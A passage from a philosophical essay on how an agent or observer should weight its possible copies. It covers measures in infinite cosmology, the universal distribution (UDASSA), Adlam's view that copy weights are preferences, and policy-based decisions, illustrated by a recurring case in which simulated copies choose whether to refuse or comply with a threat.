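Olum replies with an example in which you are outside a house with two doors, exactly one of them locked. At noon your measure makes you 99% confident that the front door is unlocked, and you know that ten seconds later it will make you 99% confident that the back door is. A tiger appears one second after noon, when you are ten seconds' run from either door. If you run to the front door, you will be almost sure on arrival that it is locked. If you run to the back door, you will be heading for a door that you think is locked when you set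 off. This is a serious objection to using such a measure for decisions, since the best act depends on when you do the calculation. Guth and Vanchurin don't insist that their kind of measure is correct, and as far as they know, nobody has the correct one.

The physicist Raphael Bousso and colleagues avoid the conflict by treating the cutoff as a real end of time. Olum agrees that this is consistent, but says it works only because it makes the universe finite. He sees no reason to believe that time ends just because a calculation needs a cutoff.

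### Do simple measures have priority?

Dorr and Arntzenius hold that reasonable priors favor simple hypotheses, and they extend this preference to measures, so they don't think we need a proof that one measure is correct. On the chessboard, the share of people in black houses tends to 1/2 as a sphere around any point grows. Orderings that give a different answer have to keep "jumping around in ever-larger leaps". One could redefine distance so that such an ordering also came from growing spheres, but Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the real distance is the one that matters in physics.

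This is a good answer to the two lists of copies if the laboratories are spread evenly through ordinary space. Any large sphere then contains about 99 simulated copies for each original, so the originals' weight is 1/100. The one-to-one list has to include originals from farther away than its simulated copies. When it includes a million of each, the originals come from a million laboratories and the simulated copies from only about ten thousand.

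Other arrangements have more than one simple measure. Dorr and Arntzenius describe an endless road with houses 100 meters apart to the west of a wall and 10 kilometers apart to the east. Growing spheres give the western houses 100/101 of the weight. But if we extend a stretch of road by the same number of houses in each direction, they get 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend a weighted average of the simple measures:

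credence that I am F = Σ_i w_i × μ_i(F)

Here μ_i(F) is the weight that measure i gives to observers who are F. The w_i add up to 1 and are generally larger for simpler measures.

If simulated copies live in the western houses and originals in the eastern ones, measuring by growing spheres gives the originals a weight of 1/101, and the agent should comply. Counting equal numbers of eastern and western houses gives them 1/2, and the agent should refuse. If the agent takes a weighted average of the two measures, it should refuse when the second gets more than about 16.5% of the weight. Dorr and Arntzenius call the second measure less general, which suggests giving it less weight, but their account doesn't settle whether that means 10% or 20%. They doubt that there is a uniquely natural way to measure simplicity. They also admit that other considerations must matter, since a measure that counts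 rocks as observers could be simple too.

Dorr and Arntzenius reject the more permissive view that an agent may use any simple measure it likes. In another of their examples, black, gray and white houses get closer and closer together as they approach an infinite cliff. Black houses make up 1/3 of the total if we count along lines running toward the cliff, but 4/7 if we count along lines parallel to it. Other arrangements can bring one answer as close to 0, and the other as close to 1, as we like. They think it would be dogmatic to adopt either extreme when a comparably simple measure supports the other.

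Evidence can settle much of the choice between measures in cosmology. A measure dominated by Boltzmann babies makes it extremely improbable that we would see background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so it hardly affects the average once we account for that observation. But if the copies in the refuse-or-comply case are the only observers, their shared evidence can't favor one set of weights over another.

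The physicist Max Tegmark has written that there is "some correct measure that nature subscribes to". Dorr and Arntzenius find such facts obscure and see no need for them. Defining nature's measure as the simple measure that best fits one's own evidence would make it depend on the observer, so it wouldn't be a fact about the universe as a whole. An ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain in the same universe, for example, could name different measures.

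On their view, favoring simple measures is part of being reasonable and doesn't reveal a distribution that exists in the world. This makes little practical difference when one measure is far simpler than the others, as on the chessboard. When several are about equally simple, the agent still has to choose the w_i, and its decision can depend on them just as it depended on the copy weights.

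## Can simplicity select the distribution?

Dorr and Arntzenius doubt that there is a uniquely natural way to measure simplicity, but an exact definition from computer science looks like a candidate. An output is simple if a short program produces it on a universal computer, which is a machine that can run any other computer's programs if given a translator. A program a few dozen bits long can print a million zeros, so that string is simple, but most million-bit strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

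The universal distribution turns program lengths into probabilities. Fix a universal computer U whose programs are self-ending, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. The weight of an output x is then

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over every program p that makes U output x. This is also the probability that U outputs x if we choose the bits of its program by tossing a fair coin. A particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries, and each extra bit halves the chance. Because the programs are self-ending, the weights of all possible outputs add up to at most 1, and we can rescale them to add up to exactly 1.

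### From programs to observers

In the late 1990s, Wei Dai suggested on an internet mailing list that this distribution could also give the probability of being a given observer. Hal Finney, another member of the list, took up the idea. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, describes it as the universal distribution plus the "absolute self selection assumption". The view is usually called UDASSA, after these initials. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano arrived at the same view independently in 2011.

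Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a piece of conscious experience too short to contain any noticeable change. It proposes treating your present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the universal distribution. That distribution assigns weights to strings of bits, so applying it to people requires expressing an experience as a string. In principle, this could be done by scanning a brain at one moment and encoding the scan in some standard format. The weight of the resulting string is the weight of that experience.

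A program could contain the whole scan, but it would have to be very long. Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. One part computes a universe, and the other finds an observer in it and outputs that observer's state. The second part works as an address. If the description of world w takes L(w) bits and the address of copy i takes A_w(i) bits, the program contributes

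2^(−L(w)) × 2^(−A_w(i))

The first factor works like a prior over worlds. Rescaling the second within a world gives the copy weights:

m_w(i) = 2^(−A_w(i)) / Σ_j 2^(−A_w(j))

Simplicity therefore supplies both distributions that an expected value over copies needs. Christiano contrasts this with the usual procedure, which uses simplicity to choose a universe and then some other rule to choose an observer in it.

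Moving from experiences to copies, however, requires an extra assumption. Subjectively identical copies may all correspond to the same string, and the universal distribution gives a string one weight, no matter how many people share it. *UDASSA* discusses this problem in the Sleeping Beauty case, where Beauty's three possible awakenings feel the same. It suggests storing a different number for each awakening in a part of her brain that she can't consciously read, so that the strings differ. Otherwise we have to sort the programs by which copy they find, which works only if the programs do divide into a world and an address. Finney suspects that they do, but doesn't prove it.

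### What the rule can do

Weighting copies by address length works for infinite populations without giving up countable additivity. Suppose infinitely many copies live in numbered rooms, and each copy's address is its room number. The numbers become self-ending if each is written in binary with one fewer zero in front of it than it has digits. Room 1 becomes 1, room 2 becomes 010, room 3 becomes 011 and room 4 becomes 00100. An address of n digits gets a weight of 2^-n, so room 1 has a weight of 1/2, the next two rooms have 1/8 each, the next four have 1/32 each, and so on. The groups add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. The copies can't all have equal weights, but here the inequality follows from a general rule.

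It also limits how much a theory can gain by predicting more copies. In this example, the first 1,048,575 rooms have all but about a millionth of the weight. A theory with infinitely many copies therefore has almost no advantage over one with a million, and the presumptuous philosopher can no longer dismiss the smaller theory just because it predicts fewer copies.

The same limit applies to threats in the refuse-or-comply case. Suppose the original has a seven-bit address, and so a weight of 1/128, whether or not anybody runs simulations. All the simulated copies together can then weigh at most 127 times as much. Complying is better only if the simulations have a prior probability above about 8%, however many somebody threatens to run. But seven bits is optimistic for an address that has to pick out one brain in a universe. If the address takes 300 bits, simulated copies could outweigh the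 original by up to about 10⁹⁰ to one, and the limit would be no practical help.

Boltzmann brains might also have long addresses, since a program would have to specify where in an endless future to look. But a program can shorten the address by first finding an ordinary observer and then searching for later brains in the same state. If the search instruction takes 20 bits, all the Boltzmann brains that programs can reach this way have a combined weight of about a millionth of the ordinary observer's, even if there are infinitely many of them.

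Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* describes another advantage of address weights. Suppose you instead regard yourself as a random chunk of the universe. If there are N chunks of your size, the probability of being any particular one is 1/N, which is the same penalty as adding log₂ N bits to the program. A solipsist theory, on which only your experiences exist, could avoid this penalty. Its program could compute an ordinary universe, use a compact address to find you and discard everything else. If the address and the instruction to discard take fewer than log₂ N bits, solipsism comes out more likely than the ordinary universe. With address weights, both theories are penalized for the same address, so this construction no longer gives solipsism an advantage. Tomasik notes that some other compact description of a solipsist world might still do so.

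### Four bits

If the original's address in the refuse-or-comply case is k bits shorter than each simulated copy's, its weight is 2^k/(2^k + 99):

| k | Weight of the original | Value of refusing | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 0.564 | 56.4 | 4.4 |

The agent should comply if the difference is three bits and refuse if it is four. Four bits is half the space a computer commonly uses to store one letter.

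One reason to expect the original to have the shorter address is that a program that looks for a simulated copy has to specify which of the 99 to find, which takes about seven bits. If the original is otherwise as easy to find as the computer that runs the simulations, k is 7 and the agent should refuse. But a mental state may be easier to read from a computer's memory than from living tissue. If reading the living brain takes seven more bits, k is 0 and the agent should comply. Nobody has written either program, and an informal guess at their lengths could easily be wrong by far more than seven bits.

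### Which universal computer?

Finney calls the universal distribution "dominant" and thinks it may be the only natural choice. Dominance means that, for any other computable distribution, the universal distribution gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight the other gives it. This is a strong property when there are infinitely many strings, but with a hundred copies it rules out very little. Any two distributions that give every copy some weight are within a constant factor of each other, even if one weights the copies equally and the other puts 99% on the original.

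There are also many universal distributions, one for each universal computer. If programs can be translated between two such computers, in either direction, by adding at most c bits, then switching computers can change any string's weight by a factor of up to 2^c. Since one copy's weight can rise while another's falls, the ratio between them can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c). A c of only 2 can therefore turn equal weights into a ratio of 16, which is enough to reverse the choice. Even a compact translator between two computers is likely to need hundreds of bits.

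For example, suppose every copy has a 20-bit address on U, so all hundred have the same weight. Define a computer V that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V runs the rest exactly as U would. If it is 1, V treats the rest as the description of a world and outputs the state of the original in it. V can run any of U's programs with one extra bit, so it is universal too. On V, the original needs only the first bit as its address, while each simulated copy needs that bit plus its 20-bit address. The original therefore weighs about a million times as much as any simulated copy, and the agent should refuse. Another computer could give the shorter address to simulated copy 57 instead.

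V is plainly contrived, but requiring a simple universal computer does not by itself rule it out. We can measure a computer's simplicity only by describing it on some computer, and V is very simple when described on V.

Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, admits that if one universal computer makes heads more likely and another makes tails more likely, "they can't both be right". He hopes it will someday become obvious that one universal computer is the basic unit and the others are variants of it, though he concedes this may sound unlikely. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, is more pessimistic and says we don't even know what a justification for choosing one computer over the rest would look like.

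The choice of computer matters less when the universal distribution is used to predict data. The starting odds between two hypotheses may depend on the computer, but they differ by at most a fixed factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. Identical copies share all their evidence, so in their case evidence never outweighs the factor.

Even simple ways of writing addresses can lead to different probabilities. *UDASSA* gives two ways to write them for Sleeping Beauty. If all three awakenings have equally long addresses, her confidence in heads should be 1/3. If one bit records how the coin landed and, after tails, a second bit records the day, it should be 1/2. The rule therefore can't settle the dispute between thirders and halfers unless we specify how to write the addresses.

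In the refuse-or-comply case, we could number the copies from 1 to 100 and use seven bits for every number, which gives equal weights. With the self-ending numbers from the infinite example, the original has a weight of about 0.51 if it is number 1, so the agent should refuse, but only about 0.0001 if it is number 100, so the agent should comply.

### Finding the shortest address

Even with a fixed computer, nobody can calculate the weights exactly. To find M(x), we would need to know which programs eventually output x, and no general procedure can determine whether a given program will ever stop. We can approximate the weight from below by running more programs for longer. Finney considers this good enough for his purposes, but says he doesn't know of any bounds on the approximation's accuracy. In the refuse-or-comply case, an agent that has found equally short addresses for all the copies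 can't rule out a program four bits shorter that leads to the original.

The length of an address is hard to guess because an address needn't be a set of coordinates. Tomasik imagines a square grid of M × M cells, all containing 0 except for one that contains a 1. The coordinates of the 1 take log₂(M²) bits. A program could instead search the grid for the 1. Tomasik's Python version has 70 characters, or 560 bits, so it is shorter than the coordinates if the grid is large enough. To find a person, a program might look for chunks of matter that are about 60% water and then count through them. So the length of an address depends on everything else in the world and on how cleverly one can search it.

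Finney finds that long addresses also cause trouble for the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics. The universe keeps branching, so an observer's address must pick out one branch from an enormous number, which seems to make the observer's weight practically zero. A universe with a single, truly random history would do no better, because its program would have to include the result of every random event. Finney therefore considers whether most of our weight comes from a universe where a short program generates events that only look random. He calls this "really weird", and it is a strong conclusion about physics to draw from a rule for weighting observers.

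### Should it matter how easy you are to find?

Tomasik thinks address weights have counterintuitive consequences for ordinary people too. They seem to make you more likely to have been George Washington than the fourth child of an obscure slave family in South Carolina, because it takes fewer words to pick out the first president. In a reply that Tomasik reports, the commenter drnickbone argues that "president" is too complicated for a short program, which would probably use physical measurements instead. But Tomasik points out that this only changes which people are favored. If the program counts through a list of people, person number 1,000,000,000 has a shorter description than person number 1,842,017,023.

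*UDASSA* raises the same problem about moving around. If addresses measure distance from some natural starting point, your weight changes as you walk through a park, though you feel no more or less real. Someone with a giant arrow pointing at them would also be easier to find. Suppose somebody puts up an arrow outside the original's building while the copies in the refuse-or-comply case are deciding what to do, and none of them can see it. If this shortens the original's address by four bits, the agent should refuse instead of complying. It would be strange if the right choice depended on an arrow that has no effect on any copy's experiences or rewards.

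Hardware can affect a copy's weight in a similar way. Finney takes an observer-moment's weight to depend on the fraction of the universe's resources it uses. He infers that if people learn to make minds much smaller or faster, we should be surprised to have one, unless such minds are numerous enough to compensate. If a larger computer offers more places from which to read the same mental state, it will give its copy more weight. But a program could find the computer once and then track it as a whole, in which case the computer's size might make little difference. To tell how much size matters, we would have to know which kind of program is shorter.

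One defense is that anyone who keeps countable additivity must weight some copies more than others in a world with infinitely many. If we used equal weights whenever the population was finite, the relative weight of two neighbors could depend on whether infinitely many copies exist elsewhere. This is a reason to allow unequal weights in finite worlds too, but not a reason to base them on program length. Tomasik considers whether the universe might run computations more often if they are easier to locate, which would give address lengths a physical meaning. He sees no reason why the frequencies should halve with each additional bit.

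Address lengths could also serve as caring weights, so that the agent cares more about the rewards of copies that are easier to locate. Tomasik finds this "repugnant" because he thinks the same computation should count equally however hard it is to locate. He quotes Christiano, who concedes that anyone who dislikes the rule as a way of distributing moral value should, to that extent, also reject it as a prior over experiences.

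### Why Dai gave it up

Dai abandoned the view in two messages on 26 September 2007. Besides the choice of computer, he worried about structures that no computer can produce. Mathematics describes many of these, such as a device that can determine whether any given program will stop. The universal distribution gives zero probability to a world containing such a device, so no observation could convince someone who started with that distribution that the device exists. Dai feared that people would build this assumption into an AI, which could then never abandon it. The logician Bruno Marchal replied that even a simple formal system for arithmetic can prove that non-computable things exist. But an agent that can prove theorems about such things could still give zero probability to encountering one.

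Dai tried a replacement based on the length of an object's description in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics. But then he had to choose a set theory, and he couldn't be sure that everything that might exist is a set.

He also came to doubt that an agent needs such a distribution at all. In the earlier of the two messages reprinted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer you can't escape. He rolls a fair ten-sided die and asks you to guess whether it landed on 0. If you are right, he will support your family. But if it did land on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer, and all 91 of you will give the same answer. The other nine results have one observer each, so 91 of the 100 possible observers are in the world where the die landed on 0, and the self-selection assumption makes you 91% confident of 0. Dai would still answer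 "no", because that answer wins support for the family in nine cases out of ten.

One commenter on Dai's reprinted message objects that the universal distribution wouldn't give 91%. A program needs about log₂ 90, or 6.5, extra bits to specify which duplicate you are, which could cancel the effect of their number and leave the probability at 10%. Another commenter accepts the 91% but says it doesn't justify betting on 0, because the family receives the money only once, however many copies guess correctly.

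Neither reply affects Dai's point that he could find the best answer without asking which copy he was. But he could do that partly because everything he wants happens to his family. In the refuse-or-comply case, each copy earns its own reward, so an agent comparing the two acts still has to decide how much each reward counts. Dai answers that measures can represent how much one cares about different outcomes, and "therefore can be subjective". He later developed this approach into a theory about choosing policies. An agent may still care most about the copies with the shortest addresses, but on Dai's view that is a preference, and an agent who cares about all hundred copies equally hasn't miscalculated.

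## Does anything make one distribution the right one?

Dai came to treat copy weights as a preference after failing to find a rule for them that he could justify. Adlam argues that no such rule exists. On this view, if you already know every fact about the world, the laws of probability are the only constraint on your credences about which copy you are. In the refuse-or-comply case, an agent that gives the original a weight of 1/100 would then be as rational as one that gives it 100/199.

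A rule might have a practical justification, because following it gets you what you want, or an epistemic one, because following it leads you to true beliefs. Adlam rejects both kinds of justification for copy weights. Those who disagree usually ask how many copies would win their bets, and how many would be right, if every copy used the same weights.

### No process to match

Adlam explains why equal credences often work well under ordinary uncertainty. Some ways of dividing up the possibilities, such as the six sides of a die, seem natural to us because they match the symmetries of processes we deal with every day. An equal split is then a sensible guess about the process, and we can test it. Adlam quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who credits any success of the method to "the good fortune that nature fits" the model we started with.

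No process puts an agent in one copy rather than another, so an equal split between copies isn't a guess about anything. Symmetry in the process that made the copies doesn't justify the split either. Sebens and Carroll, for example, derive their weights for quantum branches by changing an observer's surroundings in ways that they think shouldn't affect her credences. Adlam replies that any symmetries here belong to the process that creates all the branches and their observers together. They would bear on the weights only if they belonged to a process that selected one of those observers to be you.

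Azhar and colleagues think probabilistic reasoning needs much less than this. Physicists often estimate a quantity by averaging over many random samples, using "random" numbers that usually come from a deterministic program. Everybody still treats the next binary digit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, because nobody has a practical way to predict it. So we can use equal credences where nothing random happens. But a process still produces the digits, so anyone who doubts the equal odds can run the program and count the zeros, whereas nobody can do a similar check for copies.

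Azhar and colleagues also object to leaving the weights unspecified. Someone in the path of a tornado has to run in some direction, even if the probabilities of the tornado's possible paths are unknown. This is a fair objection to using no weights at all, but Adlam lets the agent use any consistent weights it likes.

### Whose winnings count?

The practical argument starts from a contrast with ordinary bets. If you bet repeatedly on a loaded die and want to win as much as possible in the long run, you can't work out the probability of a six from that goal. Even if you changed the goal, for instance by valuing later winnings less than earlier ones, you would still have to examine the die or roll it.

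With copies, the goal is enough. Let W_S(i) be what copy i wins if every copy follows strategy S, and let c_i be how much that copy's winnings count. The goal is then to maximize

G = Σ_i c_i × W_S(i)

Dividing every c_i by the same total doesn't change which strategy comes out best. So the best strategy is the one that maximizes expected winnings for an agent with the credences

p_i = c_i / Σ_j c_j

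Once we have chosen the weights c_i, nothing is left to investigate. Any weights are allowed except negative ones, which Adlam would rule out because an agent that used them would accept bets on which every copy is sure to lose.

Adlam applies this to the five copies whose different rations during a year in a coma leave them with masses in the ratio 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. On waking, and before learning anything about its mass, each copy bets on which of these numbers set its ration. They are subjectively identical, so they all make the same bet, and the possible bets turn out as follows:

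| All five bet on | Copies that win | Share of the total mass that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/18 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/18 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/18 |
| 10 | 1 | 10/18 |

If every copy's winnings count equally, the copies should bet on 1. The philosopher David Albert imagines someone who cares more about heavier successors because "more is better". Copies who share that attitude should bet on 10, even though they agree with the first group about everything that happened in the experiment.

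The example supports Adlam less than it seems to, because the experimenters assign the numbers at random. The copy in any particular bed has a one in five chance of getting the 10, so a copy that knew its bed should be 20% confident of having the 10. This is true for every bed, so it seems that a copy that doesn't know its bed should be 20% confident too. It could still bet on 10 because it cares more about winning if it is heavy, but the bet would then reflect its values rather than its credences. To get a case of pure self-location, we would have to remove the lottery, for example by always giving the largest ration to the bed nearest the door.

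The same difficulty affects Adlam's more realistic example. Most Boltzmann brains disappear before they could enjoy any winnings, so it seems reasonable to ignore their winnings and always bet that you aren't one. But someone almost certain of being a Boltzmann brain could make the same bet, since the prize is worth having only if they are wrong. Similarly, nobody would bet on the world ending tomorrow, however likely it was, but that doesn't make its probability a matter of what we care about.

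Adlam is right that success at betting can't determine copy weights, but the weights could still be more than preferences. This may not matter to an agent that only has to choose an act, because the expected-value formula multiplies each copy's weight by its reward, and doubling either has the same effect.

### What rationality leaves open

Adlam takes the idea of caring weights from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who proposed it for the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics. The weights on branches would measure how much an observer should care about what happens on each, rather than the observer's uncertainty. Greaves thinks squared amplitudes are the only realistic choice, partly because the number of branches isn't well defined, so we can't count them and weight them equally.

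Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, agrees that it is better to appeal to caring than to uncertainty here, but denies that rationality determines how much to care. Rationality guides how we act on our preferences, but "it doesn't dictate preference itself". Adlam quotes this line and applies it to copies.

Price imagines making a decision that will affect several children, when all you care about is their total happiness. You then learn that you will be reincarnated as one of them. You could start caring only about that child and work out the probability of becoming each one, but nothing requires you to. You already knew that every child would live with the results. If instead you learned that only one of the children would survive, you would need probabilities, because you wouldn't know whose happiness was at stake. Copies are like the children who all survive, except that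 Price's decision-maker chooses before becoming anyone, while a copy that has to refuse or comply already exists and may want a reward for itself. Caring weights don't give the probability that it will get one.

Price's objection also goes further than Adlam's, because it applies to weighted sums in general. Suppose you can leave $1,000 to each of your seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would prefer the equal split because they find the other unjust. A weighted sum with non-negative weights can't rank the equal split higher, since no child gets more under it and six get less. Someone who thinks about copies this way has no copy weights, so p_i = c_i / Σ_j c_j describes only some of the preferences a rational agent might have.

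In another of Price's cases, a shark bites off your right leg. A clinic offers to clone you and give you the clone's leg, which leaves a legless twin in another ward. Price is uncomfortable with this, and learning that the twin is on a very low-weight branch doesn't help. Ordinarily we accept a small risk of a terrible outcome because the person who would suffer it will probably never exist. When every branch is real, the victim certainly exists, so we need some other reason to count their suffering for less on a low-weight branch. Greaves suggests that there is *less* of a successor on such a branch, but Price doesn't see why that should matter if the successor is real.

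The philosopher David Papineau offers a possible defense for treating one set of weights as correct without justifying it. He thinks acting on ordinary probabilities is no better justified. People want good results, not results that were probable, and philosophers don't agree on why it is rational to act on objective probabilities. If we accept acting on them as a basic rule, perhaps we can accept another basic rule for branches. Price replies that probabilities are like maps drawn for people who have to act without knowing everything, so using them to guide action needs no further explanation. But there must first be something to be uncertain about, and Price thinks the many-worlds view doesn't provide it.

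That last step is harder to apply to copies than to branches, because even a copy that knows every physical fact can be uncertain which copy it is. A basic rule for copies, such as equal weighting, would at least address that uncertainty. But Papineau's comparison doesn't determine which rule to adopt, and an agent could also adopt weighting by mass as a basic rule.

### If everybody makes the same bet

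In Bostrom's dungeon, 90% of the prisoners are in one kind of cell and 10% are in another, and none of them can tell which kind he is in. Bostrom argues that each should be 90% confident of being in the majority, because if they all had any other credence, a bookmaker could be sure of taking money from them as a group.

Suppose there are 100 prisoners, 90 of them in the majority, and each is 80% confident of being in the majority. Each should be willing to sell, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays the buyer a dollar if the seller is in the majority. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from everybody for $80 and collect $90. If the prisoners are 95% confident, the bookmaker can sell them the tickets instead, taking in $95 and paying out $90. The group breaks even only if each prisoner is 90% confident.

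In a similar case from Leslie, three people in one group and five thousand in another receive emeralds, and they bet on which group they are in.

Adlam's objection to judging credences by a group's total winnings applies here. When the prisoners sell at 80 cents, the 90 in the majority lose 20 cents each and the other ten gain 80 cents each, so the group loses $10 in total. If we gave the ten a fifth of the weight instead of a tenth, the gains and losses would cancel. So the bookmaker's profit shows that the prisoners made a mistake only if every prisoner's money counts equally.

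Azhar and colleagues use a case from the physicist Alexander Vilenkin. Everybody at a conference wears a hat they can't see, and about 80% of the hats are white. To register, each person must bet £100 on the color of their own hat. If they all bet on white, 80% will win, but if they bet at random, only about half will. If the same people attend 20 such conferences and always bet on white, 99.7% of them will end up ahead.

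Betting on white is surely right, even for someone who doesn't care about the other guests. But this isn't a case of pure self-location, because we can identify each guest by name and somebody gave her a particular hat. We can also follow the same guest through all 20 conferences and see how often she wins. Giving her an equal chance of getting each hat is a sensible guess about how the organizers handed them out. Adlam says the same of drivers who treat themselves as a random sample of the traffic, since a chain of causes put each driver in a particular lane. Bostrom's prisoners may also be in this position if they have different pasts. Subjectively identical copies are not, so the reason for betting on white doesn't carry over to them.

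### Counting correct predictions

Azhar and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't involve money. To support their claim that equal weighting maximizes the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions, they compare two methods in a model where many observers in the same state of mind each measure a quantity that has the same true value everywhere. The model works as follows:

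1. Each reading comes from a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1% of that value.
2. Before measuring, every observer considers all values from −10 to 10 times the true value equally likely.
3. Observers who assume they are typical take the reading itself as their best estimate.
4. Observers who assume they are atypical expect their reading to be 10% too high, so they divide it by 1.1.

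An estimate counts as correct if it is within 2% of the true value. The first method gives a correct estimate if the reading is within two standard deviations of the truth, which has a probability of 0.95. The second gives one only if the reading is between 7.8% and 12.2% too high, which has a probability of about 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The enormous difference doesn't depend on equal weighting. Suppose we count one observer's success a hundred times as much as anybody else's. Every reading has the same chance of being accurate, so the expected weighted share of correct estimates under the first method is still 0.95. The same is true for any other weights we choose without regard to the readings, so we have no reason within the model to prefer equal weights.

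Weights that depend on the readings are hard to justify. An observer can expect a reading 10% too high only by giving most of the weight to the very few observers who will get one. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain many such observers, and we choose weights that move the center of the bell curve up by 10%. Counting successes with those same weights reverses the result. Dividing the reading by 1.1 is then correct for about 97% of the weight, while taking it at face value is correct for less than a trillionth of a percent. These weights are perverse, but counting successes can't show that, because the result depends on which weights we use to count.

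The refuse-or-comply case shows the same dependence. Suppose every copy reports the same credence x that it is the original, and we penalize each report by the square of its error. The penalty is (1 − x)² for the original and x² for each simulated copy. If the original's weight in the count is p, the total is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

This is smallest when x = p. The best credence is 1/100 if we count each copy once, and 100/199 if we count the original a hundred times. So anyone who argues that equal weighting makes the most copies accurate has already assumed that each copy's accuracy counts equally.

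Adlam argues that we can't call some credences a good way to reach the truth until we say for whom. Adlam also considers whether truth differs from money in this respect. We may have to include Boltzmann brains when we judge whether a method leads to true beliefs, even if nobody has to care about what they win. Impartiality does seem more natural for truth, since it is hard to see why a true belief should matter less in one copy than in another. But impartiality would have to be a separate principle, similar to Builes's argument that we have no reason to favor either of two rooms. The accuracy calculation can't support this principle because the calculation depends on it.

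In a second appendix, Azhar and colleagues no longer assume that you know which universe is real. They derive their rule that a universe gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in it who share your state of mind. But their first assumption is that you should weight those observers equally in any universe you know to be real, so the derivation adds no support for equal weights.

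### From certainty to near certainty

Adlam also discusses an argument suggested by Kelvin McQueen. If you know that none of the thousand copies you might be is simulated, you can be certain that you aren't simulated. Now suppose that exactly one of them is. Almost nothing has changed, so it seems you should still be almost certain. If we keep replacing copies with simulations one at a time, and your confidence changes only slightly at each step, we get something like equal weighting.

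Adlam replies that your certainty in the first case comes from a different belief, that experiences like yours are incompatible with being a simulation. A single simulation with your experiences makes this belief false, so your credence in it should fall from 1 to 0 and stay there however many ordinary copies there are. So being certain in the first case doesn't commit you to being nearly certain in the second.

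This explains the certainty without using copy weights, but it also allows you to be 99% confident that you are the simulated copy when only one in a thousand is simulated. Adlam admits that treating the two cases so differently may seem counterintuitive. Anyone who still finds that confidence absurd has a reason to require more than consistency.

### Testing theories of a very large world

A more serious problem for Adlam is how observations could test theories of a universe that contains many copies of us. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine two theories of a vast but finite universe that differ over one physical parameter. Its value is 34.31 according to the first theory and 34.59 according to the second. Observers throughout the universe perform the same experiment to measure it. About 1 in 20 will get 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1 in 1,000 if the second is. If you do the experiment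 and get 34.31, you have strong evidence for the first theory, by a factor of about 50.

But if the universe is large enough, both theories make it practically certain that *somebody* with all your memories gets 34.31. If you learn only that someone got this result, you learn nothing about which theory is true. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that we can't test such theories unless "I got 34.31" is evidence about the world in a way that "somebody got 34.31" isn't.

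They add that reasoning only from what somebody has observed also favors large universes unfairly. Suppose any given observer has a one in a million chance of having evidence exactly like yours. The probability that somebody has your evidence is about 0.001 if a theory predicts a thousand observers, and almost 1 if it predicts a billion. So whatever you observe favors the larger universe by about a thousand to one. If two theories both predict enough observers, no further observation can distinguish between them.

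Adlam accepts the premise that leads to this result, which is that purely self-locating information shouldn't change your credences about which world is actual. Information that is only superficially self-locating can change them. For example, when you look at a clock after waking, you learn how long a certain person slept, which may be evidence about their health. Adlam also thinks the double halfers are right about Sleeping Beauty.

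One could object that the laws of two theories might imply different copy weights. Learning which copy you are would then be evidence for the theory that gave that copy more weight. Adlam answers that no law can imply copy weights, because no law describes a process that puts you in one copy. And if the weights are up to us, they shouldn't influence our credences in scientific theories. Adlam therefore recommends first assigning credences to whole worlds and then dividing each world's credence among its centers. One of the methods Adlam suggests is compartmentalized conditionalization, which Isaacs and colleagues reject because of their case of the red and green lights. Dorr and Arntzenius argue against the same methods.

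Adlam could respond that an experiment like this involves only superficial self-location, because a physical process in a particular laboratory produced the reading. That works if only one laboratory fits your description of your own, but in a vast universe many would. Dorr and Arntzenius consider making the description so precise that no two observers share it, for example by including the exact value of some continuous quantity in your brain. They reject this because human beliefs can't track such values exactly. Adlam suggests that scientists could perhaps restate much of their reasoning in terms of superficial self-location, but doesn't attempt it. An earlier draft by Adlam lists "vast-world scenarios" among the kinds of reasoning that the argument may undermine.

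Dorr and Arntzenius assume from the start that some priors are better than others, so their example doesn't prove that. It does show that if we deny it, a careful measurement would give us no evidence about a theory just because the theory also predicts distant copies of us, which is hard to believe. If Adlam can't restate the reasoning, this is a good reason to think that copy weights have to satisfy more than consistency.

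The weights don't have to be equal, though. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 20 chance of getting 34.31 under the first theory and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the second. These chances are the same for every copy, so any weights that ignore the readings give the same factor of 50. We only need a rule against weights that depend on how chance events turn out for each copy. In the refuse-or-comply case, the original differs from the simulated copies in what it is, not in the result of any chance event. Weights of 1/100 and 100/199 for the original both satisfy the rule, so the agent could still either comply or refuse.

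## Can an agent decide without a distribution over its copies?

An agent that can't justify its copy weights could try to decide without them. In the refuse-or-comply case, all hundred copies have the same evidence and reason the same way, so they will all make the same choice. The agent can therefore compare what happens if every copy refuses with what happens if every copy complies, without asking which copy it is. It is then choosing a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that every copy will follow.

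### One choice for every copy

Dai had this idea several years before giving up UDASSA. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) imagines a non-conscious oracle that answers questions in whatever way best promotes some goal, such as social welfare. Most definitions of an observer exclude the oracle, so it can't reason as if it were a random observer. But it can search the possible worlds for every instance of itself that is about to answer the same question, and choose one answer for all of them.

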